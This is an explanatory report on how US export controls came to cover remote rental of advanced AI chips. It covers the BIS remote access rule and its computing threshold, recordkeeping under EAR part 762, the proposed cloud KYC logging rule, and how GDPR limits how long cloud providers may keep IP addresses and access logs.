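# Access logs and location screening for cloud AI computing in export-control enforcement

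## How renting AI chips remotely came under export control

Export controls are laws that restrict sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. The main American rules for civilian products are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Many of the items they cover are "dual-use", which the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) explains as having both commercial and military or proliferation applications. Most computers are dual-use, though the EAR also apply to purely commercial items. BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised that rule a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

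Those restrictions applied to the hardware, so a company in Beijing that could not buy the best American chips without a licence could still open an account with a data centre abroad that owned them and use them over the internet. On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule, the remote access rule, closed much of that route. Enforcing it requires different evidence from the invoices, customs declarations and delivery addresses that shipments produce. A rental produces an account, a series of payments and a log of connections, and a provider or an investigator has to work out from the log who was using the chips. Many providers also use the network address in the log to estimate a customer's country and to block some countries altogether, a practice called location screening.

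### Licences, exports and "knowledge"

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and most exports don't need one. Whether an export does depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and how the recipient will use it. BIS sorts items by classification number. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090.

The EAR cover more than exports from the United States. They also cover re-exports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which the item stays in the same foreign country but its user or use changes. A chip can therefore come back under BIS's authority years after it was installed in a data centre, even if no one moves it.

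The EAR tie many duties to "knowledge" because an exporter cannot look up a customer's future conduct the way it can look up a chip's classification. The term is broader than in ordinary speech. Under the definition that BIS (2009) quoted in an advisory opinion, knowledge of a circumstance includes certainty and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Awareness can also be inferred from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. For example, a distributor might sell a thousand chips to a small data centre company whose only large client is a Chinese AI laboratory. If the distributor has seen the client list and asks nothing further, it will have trouble arguing that it did not know where the computing power would go.

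### Why cloud computing stood outside the EAR

When a customer rents a chip remotely, the chip stays in the data centre. The customer sends it instructions and data and receives the results. Renting computing power, storage or networking in this way is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). For someone training an AI model, renting is much the same as owning the chip, since the finished model can be downloaded. For a long time, however, how export law applied depended on whether the customer rented the chip remotely or took delivery of it.

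In October 2008, a cloud provider asked BIS whether its business came under the EAR. BIS answered in January 2009 that providing computational capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". But sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals was an export. An American provider also needed a licence, whether or not any item moved, if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions under separate laws, might require its own licence.

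In 2009, BIS also said that a cloud provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service was not subject to the EAR. The EAR required the provider to consider its customers only where it knew of missile work. Even then, BIS told it to consider the user's location rather than nationality, because the restriction covered activities in or by listed countries, not their nationals living elsewhere.

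The same letter also addressed a licence exception known as APP, which let exporters send certain computers abroad without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them in person or remotely. The provider told BIS that cloud software spread work across whatever machines were free, so nobody could tell which user had accessed which machine. BIS agreed and held that the condition did not apply where individual users' access could not be distinguished, which meant setting aside an access restriction because the records to enforce it did not exist. That reasoning would be harder to defend for large AI rentals today, because providers commonly reserve identified servers for one customer.

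BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) extended the same logic to software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it. BIS wrote that when a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, no software is exported, although technology might be. Together, the opinions left cloud providers with little to do to comply. Nixon Peabody observed that the early guidance put the burden of compliance on the user of the service.

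Both opinions rested on the meaning of "export". They did not concern AI chips, and their reasoning applied however powerful the rented machine was. BIS left this interpretation in place when it began to restrict chips in 2022 because of what people could compute with them. Companies that could not lawfully receive a controlled chip could therefore still rent access to one and put it to its most valuable use.

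### How BIS moved from the buyer to the user

BIS tightened the rules on buyers first. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company, wherever it was located, if its headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) was in Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore counted as a Chinese buyer.

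In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved that test, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system, and exporters asked whether the older test had lapsed with it. BIS said that it had not in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. BIS also said there that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using chips already in place.

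A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) on chip exports to China required licensed recipients to promise "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This requirement applied only to recipients of chips under those licences. A data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese owner could still rent chips to a Chinese company, because US export controls did not bar remote access from places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

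The remote access rule went on public display on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to align the treatment of remote access with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of the technology. Unusually, BIS added that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Following an executive order, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "SI", for "super intelligence", wherever earlier rules had "AI". The new term does not affect which chips are in scope.

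### What section 744.24 requires

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It still controls the movement of a chip, or a change in the chip's use, and does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. The licence requirement depends on what the data centre will do with the chip, which lawyers call an end-use control. This explains why Wiley Rein conclude that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. It also suggests that the rule may not cover chips that have never left the United States, since they undergo no export, re-export or foreign transfer, and BIS's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers".

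The first element of section 744.24 is a covered item. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), covered items are chips classified under 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), computers under 4A090, and some related items, software and technology. A covered American chip stays in scope when built into a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value.

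A supplier needs a licence if it knows, in the EAR's wide sense, that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to or for a company of the kind described above, with its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The data centre may be in any foreign country. In early coverage, Johnson wrongly described the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries, whereas BIS wrote "wherever located". The point is easy to miss because the same rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from that second requirement as long as the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

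"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. The total includes computing power in "linked" data centres, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked when a network, which may be purely digital, lets them pool resources, share work and copy data so that they operate as one. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese and other D:5 customers from the rest.

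A data centre that had no such customers when its chips arrived may acquire one later. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer then needs a licence before crossing the threshold, even if that party had no role in the original sale. This is the largest practical change for cloud providers. Whereas the chip exporter has to assess its customer once, at the time of sale, the data centre has to keep reassessing every large tenant for as long as it runs the chips. A tenant's ownership can change without any visible change in how it uses the service.

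Commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, are exempt. BIS considers that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, which a provider may be unable to see. Two jobs by the same company, one ranking videos and the other training a language model, can look alike to the provider if they use the same account and chips for the same hours.

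Data centres that provided this volume of computing power to such companies before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to BIS. BIS will judge applications case by case. Because this is an interim final rule, it applies during the public comment period, which Morrison Foerster says ends on 19 January 2027.

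All of these steps require "robust due diligence". Data centres and chip exporters must look into direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Stan reports that US officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips, which illustrates why these checks are needed.

### The threshold in chips

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each value). The multiplication corrects for chips working faster on shorter numbers. TPP excludes the extra speed, often advertised by manufacturers, that a chip gains by skipping zeros in the data.

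Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second without that shortcut:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The line therefore falls near 760 H100s, or 95 of the eight-chip servers in which Nvidia usually sells them. For the newer B200, Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second for a server of eight, with the shortcut. That is 9,000 per chip, and 4,500 without it:

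4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

Renting out 334 B200 chips, which fit in 42 servers, is enough to cross the threshold. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, the number of chips a provider can rent out below it will shrink with each more powerful generation.

It remains unclear how BIS would count a customer's chips. Its introduction to the rule refers in one place to "an entity" and in others to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre, they exceed the threshold only if their shares are added together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for comment. TPP also measures capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses it. A company that rents 100 H100s for a year uses 876,000 chip-hours and stays far below the threshold, while one that rents 800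 for a single day uses 19,200 and exceeds it, unless BIS reads some minimum duration into the word "significant". The linking of data centres also does not clearly cover a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of two unconnected competitors, since each provider would see a customer below the threshold.

### What a provider can see

A provider learns about remote customers from contracts, company papers and their network connections. Every connection comes from an IP address, a number that identifies it on the internet. Internet companies, universities and other organisations hold these addresses in blocks, so an address belongs to a network, not a person. A proxy relays a user's traffic, so the data centre receives the proxy's address instead of the user's. A virtual private network (VPN) has the same effect because it sends traffic through an encrypted link to a server the user has chosen,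 often in another country. Many businesses use VPNs for ordinary security.

An access record is a log entry that states which account did what, when, and from which network address. Providers keep such entries for billing and security, apart from their recordkeeping duties under the EAR. An entry might show that at 02:14 on 3 March an account started a job on 800 chips from an address in Singapore. The engineer may have been in Singapore, or in Shenzhen using a VPN. Even if the provider could confirm that the engineer was in Singapore, the job would still count towards the threshold if the employer were a subsidiary of a group headquartered in Shenzhen. A job started by an engineer in Shenzhen would not count if the employer had its headquarters and ultimate parent in Germany, because section 744.24 does not depend on the user's location.

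An investigator needs to establish who used the chips, when, and from where. The time of use shows whether the rule was in force and how many chips the customer held at once, and the location may help identify the customer. Whether a licence is required depends on who the customer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

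## Which access records the law requires, and how long they may be kept

The EAR have long contained a general duty to keep records, but BIS wrote it with shipments in mind. The list of documents in part 762 includes export control documents, memoranda, notes, correspondence and contracts, but it doesn't mention logins or IP addresses. A cloud provider therefore has to work out which of its access records the duty covers, and check what it or its chip supplier promised BIS to get the chips. The Commerce Department proposed a far more explicit logging duty in January 2024. In Europe, privacy law limits how long a provider may keep the same records.

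### Whether part 762 covers a login

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 762* requires a provider to keep any record it made or obtained that relates to a covered transaction in which it took part. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a transaction. The term covers exports from the United States, any known re-export, in-country transfer or diversion of the exported items, and "any other transactions subject to the EAR". An ordinary login is none of these, on the reasoning of BIS's 2009 opinion. But a login record can still pertain to a covered transaction, and part 762 also includes "other records pertaining to the types of transactions" it covers.

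The clearest example is a customer who works on weapons, because Part 762 expressly covers services for "end-users of proliferation concern". If an American provider knowingly gives computing power to a foreign missile programme, the service itself is a covered transaction, and the log of that customer's sessions is a record of it. This coverage did not depend on the remote access rule.

The remote access rule creates a situation that providers are more likely to face. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting 800 H100s to a subsidiary of a Chinese group, the change of use counts as an in-country transfer. Log entries showing when the subsidiary's jobs began and how many chips they used relate directly to that transfer, so the catch-all should cover them. Entries for a German customer in the same building have a weaker connection, though they might help show that the Chinese subsidiary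 was not also using the remaining chips. Part 762 does not define "pertaining to", so an export lawyer would probably keep the German customer's entries, and a privacy lawyer would question whether that was justified.

Part 762 applies to anyone "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" who takes part in a covered transaction, and to anyone, in the United States or abroad, who has a recordkeeping duty under another provision of the EAR. An American cloud company is clearly covered. A Malaysian operator with no American owner might argue that owning American chips does not put it under US jurisdiction. BIS would probably disagree, and it can avoid the argument by making recordkeeping a condition of a licence.

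A larger gap is that part 762 obliges providers to keep login records but not to create them. Elsewhere in the same part, BIS specifies which details must be recorded. For firearms, these are the serial number, make, model and calibre. For certain goods going to Libya under an OFAC licence, the licensee must record where the goods will be used and which other parties "may be given temporary access to the items". This is a kind of access record, though for physical goods. Part 762 had no equivalent for chips as of June 2026, so a provider that has never logged its users' addresses has no such records to keep. For other providers, the duty applies to whatever they already log for billing and security.

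BIS also regulates the form of a record. The provider must keep the original, or a copy in a system that reproduces it completely, records every change, who made it and when, and prevents anyone from altering what it stores. The system must be able to print everything on paper, a requirement poorly suited to a log with a billion lines. For digital images, the system must also be able to find all the records of a transaction from a party's name, a country or a document number. A provider that indexes its logs only by machine and time would struggle to meet a similar requirement for them. BIS exempts 36 kinds of document, including a freight forwarder's vessel log and a mailing log for expense invoices, but no computer logs.

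The recordkeeping rules also cover some deals that never went ahead. A provider must keep records of negotiations, but not of a "mere preliminary inquiry" that it turns down, unless a reasonably prudent exporter would think the proposed deal likely to lead to a violation. Suppose a company founded last month, with a parent in Macau, asks an American provider for 2,000 B200 chips in Malaysia and will not say what they are for. If the provider refuses because it suspects a violation, it probably has to keep the emails, since that suspicion also takes the inquiry outside the exemption. A connection that location screening blocks automatically, before anyone has asked for capacity, hardly counts as an inquiry.

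### When the five years begin and end

The retention period is five years from the latest of several events, including the export of the item, any known re-export or transfer of it, and "any other termination of the transaction". The starting date is clear for a single shipment but less clear for a rental, which can go on for years.

Suppose chips leave the United States in March 2027, a Chinese-owned tenant crosses the computing threshold under a licence in June 2028, and the tenant leaves in December 2030. If the transaction is only the change of use, the five-year retention period ends in June 2033. If the transaction lasts as long as the tenancy, the period ends in December 2035, and the provider would have to keep a record of a June 2028 login for seven and a half years. Part 762 does not settle which reading is correct, but the longer one is safer for the provider because the period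 runs from the latest event. Selling the used chips to a buyer in another country in 2032 would start a new five-year period, because the sale would be a known re-export of the same item.

Once BIS or any other government agency has asked for a record, formally or informally, the provider may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five-year retention period ends.

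Storage itself costs little. If a tenant's staff and software make a million logged requests a day and each entry takes 500 bytes, five years of entries come to:

1,000,000 × 500 bytes × 365 × 5 ≈ 913 gigabytes

At two cents per gigabyte per month, a provider would pay about $18 a month to store the full archive. A tenant renting 800 H100s at two dollars per chip-hour pays that much in about 40 seconds. Making the records searchable, guarding them against theft and justifying their collection to privacy regulators costs more than storing them. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), its January rule on chip exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated the burden of five-year retention at less than one minute per response. That estimate is reasonable for filing an invoice, but BIS does not seem to have had such archives in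 mind.

Sanctions law requires records to be kept longer. OFAC raised its retention requirement from five years to ten, in line with a longer time limit for bringing sanctions cases, according to Shipping Solutions, a vendor of export software. The ten-year requirement applies to transactions under OFAC's rules, not to every cloud rental. But a provider often cannot tell in advance which sessions will matter in a sanctions case, so some will keep all their records for ten years.

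### What the remote access rule adds

BIS lists part 762 among the ten parts of the EAR that the remote access rule amends, but the change is probably an update to cross-references rather than a new logging duty. In June 2026, part 762 still cross-referenced recordkeeping duties elsewhere, including those for the AI Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions AIA, ACM and LPP. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule removes a number of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions but keeps ACM, which concerns chip manufacturing. BIS would therefore have to edit part 762 to delete the references to AIA and LPP. It may also have added a reference to the new reports on chips going to American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries. Neither edit would require providers to log connections.

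The demand for "robust due diligence" has more practical effect, although BIS's summary of the rule does not list the documents that companies should keep. The licence test indicates that a data centre needs evidence of who owns each large tenant and how much computing power that tenant could use on any given date. A data centre that relies on the exemption for recommender systems also needs evidence of what the tenant was running. Contracts, ownership papers and capacity records provide most of this evidence, and login records serve mainly as a check on it. For example, a tenant may describe itself as an independent Singapore company while all its administrators sign in from the corporate network of a group in Hangzhou.

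Such records carry a legal risk for providers because the EAR defines knowledge broadly. A log showing many connections from Hangzhou could later help BIS prove that the provider knew it was serving a Chinese company. Keeping logs for less time is a poor defence, though some providers may think it safer, because wilful avoidance also counts against a provider, and one without logs will find it hard to show what it checked. The argument for short retention is much stronger for small customers, who could not come near the threshold regardless of who owned them.

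An operator that relies on the 90-day transition will also need records from before November 2026 to show what its Chinese and other D:5 customers were renting when the rule appeared. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave such companies remote access. An operator with such customers would be unwise to delete their records now, even if it believes part 762 never covered those records.

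### Promises made in return for chips

BIS can obtain more through a licence than through its general rules, because an applicant who wants the chips has to accept the conditions. For example, applications to export certain chips to China or Macau had faced a presumption of denial. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews them case by case if the exporter supplies a set of certifications, several of which concern remote users. The rule covers chips below 21,000 TPP and below a limit on memory speed, including Nvidia's H200.

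The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's KYC procedures for keeping out military users, weapons programmes and companies on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List. It must also give BIS a list of any intended remote IaaS users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) trained on those chips to undisclosed users without BIS's authorisation.

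None of these certifications mentions IP addresses or access logs. But location matters more here than under section 744.24, because a remote user in Minsk belongs on the list even if its parent company is German. An access record from a Belarusian network would therefore help show whether the list was complete. The list also contains only "intended" users, meaning those the parties expect when they apply. To find out a year later whether anyone else had used the chips, BIS or the exporter would need records of actual use.

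BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant elements of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. This is difficult for the exporter, which makes the certifications in the United States while the logs are in a data centre in China. A prudent exporter would include a right to inspect those logs in the sales contract, although a Chinese recipient may be unable or unwilling to grant it.

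BIS asks more directly about logs in its validated end-user programme, under which it vets a company in advance so that exporters can ship to it without a licence for each order. BIS extended the programme to data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries in October 2024. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) requires applicants to submit a "logging and monitoring plan" and their process for managing tenants' identities and access. Applicants must also describe how much computing power the various uses require and, unless a law forbids it, list their current and potential customers.

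BIS does not prescribe what the logs must contain or how long the data centre must keep them. It reviews the applicant's own plan and can set conditions in the approval letter. Its examples include barring people who work for countries of concern, limiting the computing power available to them, and admitting US officials for inspections. Approved data centres report twice a year, by 15 January and 15 July, with a list of current customers and "a description of their utilization". Part 762 requires exporters and re-exporters to keep all records relating to the authorisation. The data centre must let officials review its own records.

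The half-yearly customer list comes closer than any login record to what section 744.24 requires, because it connects a named customer with an amount of use. But the programme is small, and BIS expected only ten applications as a result of the rule. The AI Diffusion Rule later split the programme into a universal and a national version. BIS has since rescinded that rule, which probably restored something close to the 2024 design. Applicants should check the current text of section 748.15.

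### The warning signs of May 2025

When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also published guidance for companies that sell chips or computing power. In one document it warned that exporting chips to a foreign IaaS provider may require a licence if the exporter knows that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company from China or another D:5 country, and that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In another it listed warning signs of diversion, including a buyer that had never bought advanced chips before the controls of October 2022, a company with no real presence online, and a data centre that cannot confirm that it has enough power and cooling for the chips.

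These signs mostly concern a customer's history and premises, which a provider checks when it takes the customer on. The guidance creates no duty to log connections and sets no retention period. But a company that sees a published warning sign and carries on without asking questions gives BIS evidence of knowledge. Providers therefore have a strong reason to write down each sign, the questions they asked and the answers they received. Without that record, an investigator three years later cannot easily tell whether someone resolved a warning sign by telephone or ignored it.

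### The proposal to log foreign customers' IP addresses

The most explicit American text on access records comes from cybersecurity policy, not export control. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could obtain evidence. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them.

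The required records included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. They also included "internet Protocol addresses used for access or administration" and "the date and time of each such access or administrative action". The order linked these entries to "ongoing verification" that the foreign customer still owned the account. This is a narrower purpose than locating the user, since a sudden change of IP address can show that somebody has sold or stolen an account even if neither address shows where the user is.

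An executive order of this kind instructs a department but does not itself bind companies. Commerce first asked for comments in September 2021 and published a proposed rule in January 2024. Each American provider would have had to run a customer identification programme, make sure its foreign resellers ran one too, and certify its programme to Commerce every year. Providers would have had to record the IP addresses and times, among other information, and keep the records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, compared with five years under part 762.

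Trade associations and cloud companies objected, among other things, that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would in effect cover Americans as well. Commerce had heard similar complaints in 2021. In its 2024 draft, it partly addressed them by letting each provider design procedures to suit its size and risks, and by offering an exemption to providers with an approved programme for deterring abuse. These measures reduce the burden, but providers would still need to sort foreign customers from domestic ones.

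Critics also argued that hackers would use stolen identities and VPNs, so the burden would fall on honest customers. This objection is right about a careful attacker who opens one account, but less persuasive about someone who opens twenty, because a repeated address, payment card or login time can connect accounts under different names. It is weaker still for export control, because a company that wants 800 advanced chips for several months has to sign a contract and make large payments, which is hard to do under a stolen name.

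Another objection was that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. India offers some evidence, because its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a comparable requirement in April 2022. Data centres, cloud companies and VPN services there must keep customers' verified names and addresses, the IP address and time of registration, and the customer's "ownership pattern" for five years after the customer leaves. They must also keep system logs for 180 days. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and other VPN companies removed their servers from India in response, but the large cloud companies stayed. VPN companies had more reason to leave because they sell anonymity, and big cloud providers are reluctant to give up the Indian market, so the comparison shows only that such a duty is workable.

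The proposal also called for providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. That requirement rested on a separate order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Executive Order 13984, which instructs Commerce to regulate customer identification, remained in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not finalised, based on a text from March 2025. Without a final rule, providers do not have to follow the proposal.

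Even a final version of the proposal would have left out some companies covered by the remote access rule. Commerce aimed the proposal at American providers and their resellers, whereas section 744.24 applies to overseas data centres regardless of who owns them. The proposal would not have required a Malaysian company that bought its own chips and sold computing power under its own name to keep logs, although BIS now worries about this kind of company.

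### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, and the bill went to the Senate. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to let BIS control a foreign person's remote access to a listed item as it controls exports of that item.

The House text does not specify what access records must contain or how long they must be kept. It could still affect whether part 762 covers them, because that part applies to every transaction subject to the EAR. If BIS used the new power to make remote access such a transaction, a login to a controlled chip would be part of the transaction, and a provider under US jurisdiction would struggle to argue that part 762 did not cover its login records. BIS would still need a separate rule to require providers to create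 particular records.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Records about remote users | Period | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR part 762 | Any record relating to a covered transaction; no mention of logins or IP addresses | Five years from the latest relevant event | Binding |
| Remote access rule, section 744.24 | "Robust due diligence", including ownership; BIS's summary lists no log fields | Part 762 for covered records | Binding |
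| January 2026 rule on H200-class chips | KYC procedures and a list of intended remote users, by location and ownership | Part 762 | Condition of case-by-case licence review |
| Validated end-user programme for data centres | Logging plan; customers and their use of computing power | Reports every six months; part 762 for exporters' records | Condition of approval |
| BIS guidance of May 2025 | Warning signs; no log fields | None | Guidance, but relevant to "knowledge" |
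| Executive Order 13984 | Identity, payment and contact details; IP address, date and time of each access | None | Binds the Commerce Department, not providers |
| Proposed IaaS rule of January 2024 | The same kinds of record, for American providers and their resellers | Two years after closure or last use | Proposal |
| Remote Access Security Act | None | None | Bill; the House passed it in January 2026 |
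| CERT-In directions (India) | Identity, ownership, IP address and time at registration; system logs | Five years after the customer leaves; 180 days for system logs | Binding in India |

### How long European law lets a provider keep an IP address

A provider with a data centre in Frankfurt must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR protects people, not companies, but a corporate customer's access records usually concern people too, such as the engineers who log in.

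The leading case on IP addresses is *Breyer*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in October 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, had sued the federal government for storing the IP addresses of visitors to its websites. Many of these addresses were dynamic, meaning that the visitor's internet company changed them from time to time, and the government could not identify a visitor from the address alone. The court held that such an address is still personal data if the website's operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet company's help. A cloud provider rarely needs that help because it already stores a user name with the address, so it should treat most of its access records as personal data.

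The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary" for the purpose, with no fixed limit in months or years. Every use of the data also needs a legal basis. Compliance with a legal obligation is one such basis, but the obligation must arise under the law of the EU or a member state, so the American retention rule in part 762 does not qualify. The provider will usually have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, which means weighing its reasons for keeping the data against the interests of the people concerned.

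Avoiding a violation of US export law is a serious reason to keep access records, and the court accepted in *Breyer* that keeping an online service running can also justify storing IP addresses. How long a provider can justify keeping records depends on whose they are. It can readily defend a five-year period for the logins of a tenant that rents 800 H100s and has a parent company in Shenzhen, but would have much more trouble defending the same period for a student who rented one chip for a weekend.

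The Court of Justice has also ruled on laws that force telecommunications companies to retain data about everyone. In *SpaceNet*, in September 2022, it rejected a German law that required companies to store traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. However, it allowed states to make companies retain everyone's IP addresses, where these are assigned to the source of a connection, to protect national security or fight serious crime, but only for as long as strictly necessary. In *La Quadrature du Net*, in April 2024, the court accepted such retention for fighting crime in general, provided that companies keep the addresses strictly apart from other data so that nobody can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's private life.

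Neither judgment directly decides how long a cloud provider may keep its own logs, because both concern state orders to communications companies under a separate EU directive. But they indicate that the court considers an IP address alone less intrusive than a history of someone's activity, and the access records that matter for export control contain both. A log that links a named engineer to an IP address, a time and a job on 800 chips has none of the separation the court required in 2024.

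The European Commission consulted in 2025 on new EU-wide retention rules, ahead of a possible proposal in 2026. In December 2025, Germany's justice ministry published a draft law that would require internet access companies to keep records for three months of which customer had which IP address. These plans matter even to cloud providers they do not cover, because once an internet company has deleted its assignment records, an old IP address in a cloud log can be traced to a network but no longer to a household. Keeping a home user's IP address for five years then does little to identify anyone, which weakens the case that it is necessary. The fixed IP address of a company's office stays useful for longer.

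A single retention period for all customers is therefore hard to justify. A provider could delete most access records after the few months it needs them for security, and keep records longer for any tenant that rents several hundred advanced chips. Few customers are that large, nearly all of them are companies, and the provider knows from the first day how many chips each has reserved. Selecting tenants by capacity works better than keeping five years of records only for those with known owners in China, Macau or another D:5 country, because a provider may discover a tenant's ownership late. Under the ownership rule, a provider that learned in the fourteenth month that a Singapore tenant belonged to a Chinese group would already have deleted the logs from the first year.

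## What an access record should contain: who, when and from where

Keeping a large tenant's logs for longer helps only if they contain the right entries. By default, a cloud provider's many separate logging systems record the commands a customer sends to the cloud, such as starting a server, but much less of what people then do on the server.

### One customer's path through a cluster

Suppose a Singapore company rents 100 servers, each with eight H100s, in a Malaysian data centre, trains a language model on them and downloads the result. When someone opens the company's account, the provider's sign-up and billing systems store the company's name, contact and payment details, and usually the IP address used to submit the form.

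An engineer then signs in to the console, the website where customers manage their services. The provider's identity system logs the attempt whether or not it succeeds. Logpoint's *AWS CloudTrail Log Reference* reproduces one such entry from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. The entry records a failed login in April 2021. It includes the user name, the IP address and a description of the browser, and shows that the user gave no second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

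Next, the engineer asks for the 100 servers. The request goes to the provider's application programming interface (API), which receives requests from the console and from customers' own software. The provider's management log records the engineer's request.

Once the servers are running, the engineer opens a remote shell, a text window for typing commands on a distant machine, usually through a protocol called SSH. The management log normally has no entry for this step because the engineer connects to the server without going through the API. The server's operating system logs the SSH login, including the user name and IP address, but the tenant controls that file and can delete it. Some providers also offer a shell that runs through their API, in which case the management log records at least that a session began.

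The provider's record of a training job depends on how the tenant runs it. With a managed training service, the tenant starts a job by sending an API request that states the type and number of machines. If the tenant runs its own scheduler, the program that divides machines among jobs, only the tenant has a record of who started which job, and the provider sees only that, say, 100 servers are busy.

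Finally, the engineer downloads the model weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If the engineer saves the file to the provider's storage service and downloads it from there, the service can log the transfer, but only if someone has turned that logging on. If the engineer copies the file over SSH, the only trace outside the server may be a flow record, which lists a network connection's addresses, ports, times and number of bytes.

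| Step | Where the record is | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Sign-up and billing systems | Yes |
| Console login | Identity system or management log | Yes |
| Request for servers | Management log | Yes |
| SSH session | Operating system of the rented server | Usually, but under the tenant's control |
| Training job | Management log for a managed service; otherwise the tenant's scheduler | Yes for a managed service |
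| Download of weights | Storage data log or network flow log | Usually no |

The download gives the tenant its finished model, and it is also the step that default settings are most likely to miss.

### Orders to the cloud and data passing through it

AWS keeps these records in a service called CloudTrail. Customers can set up a "trail", which copies log entries into storage they choose. According to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, trails log management events, such as creating a user or starting a server, by default. Customers can pay to log data events too, such as reading a stored file. Network activity events are API calls that travel over a customer's private connection to AWS, and they are logged only if the connection's owner turns on that logging.

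Session logs record the commands a person types and what the machine returns. They are the most revealing logs and the most intrusive, since they can capture passwords and trade secrets. A provider seldom needs them for section 744.24, because what an engineer types doesn't affect the size of a rental or who owns the tenant. They would help mainly with the exemption for recommender systems, where the purpose of the work matters.

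CloudTrail is also a tool for the customer. AWS's sample log entry shows a user called Mary_Major starting logging on a trail, and a user with the right permissions can also stop it. AWS keeps a basic history of management events even when no trail is logging, but a provider that needs evidence about a tenant cannot rely on logs that the tenant configures, so it has to collect its own copy.

### The six items in AU-3

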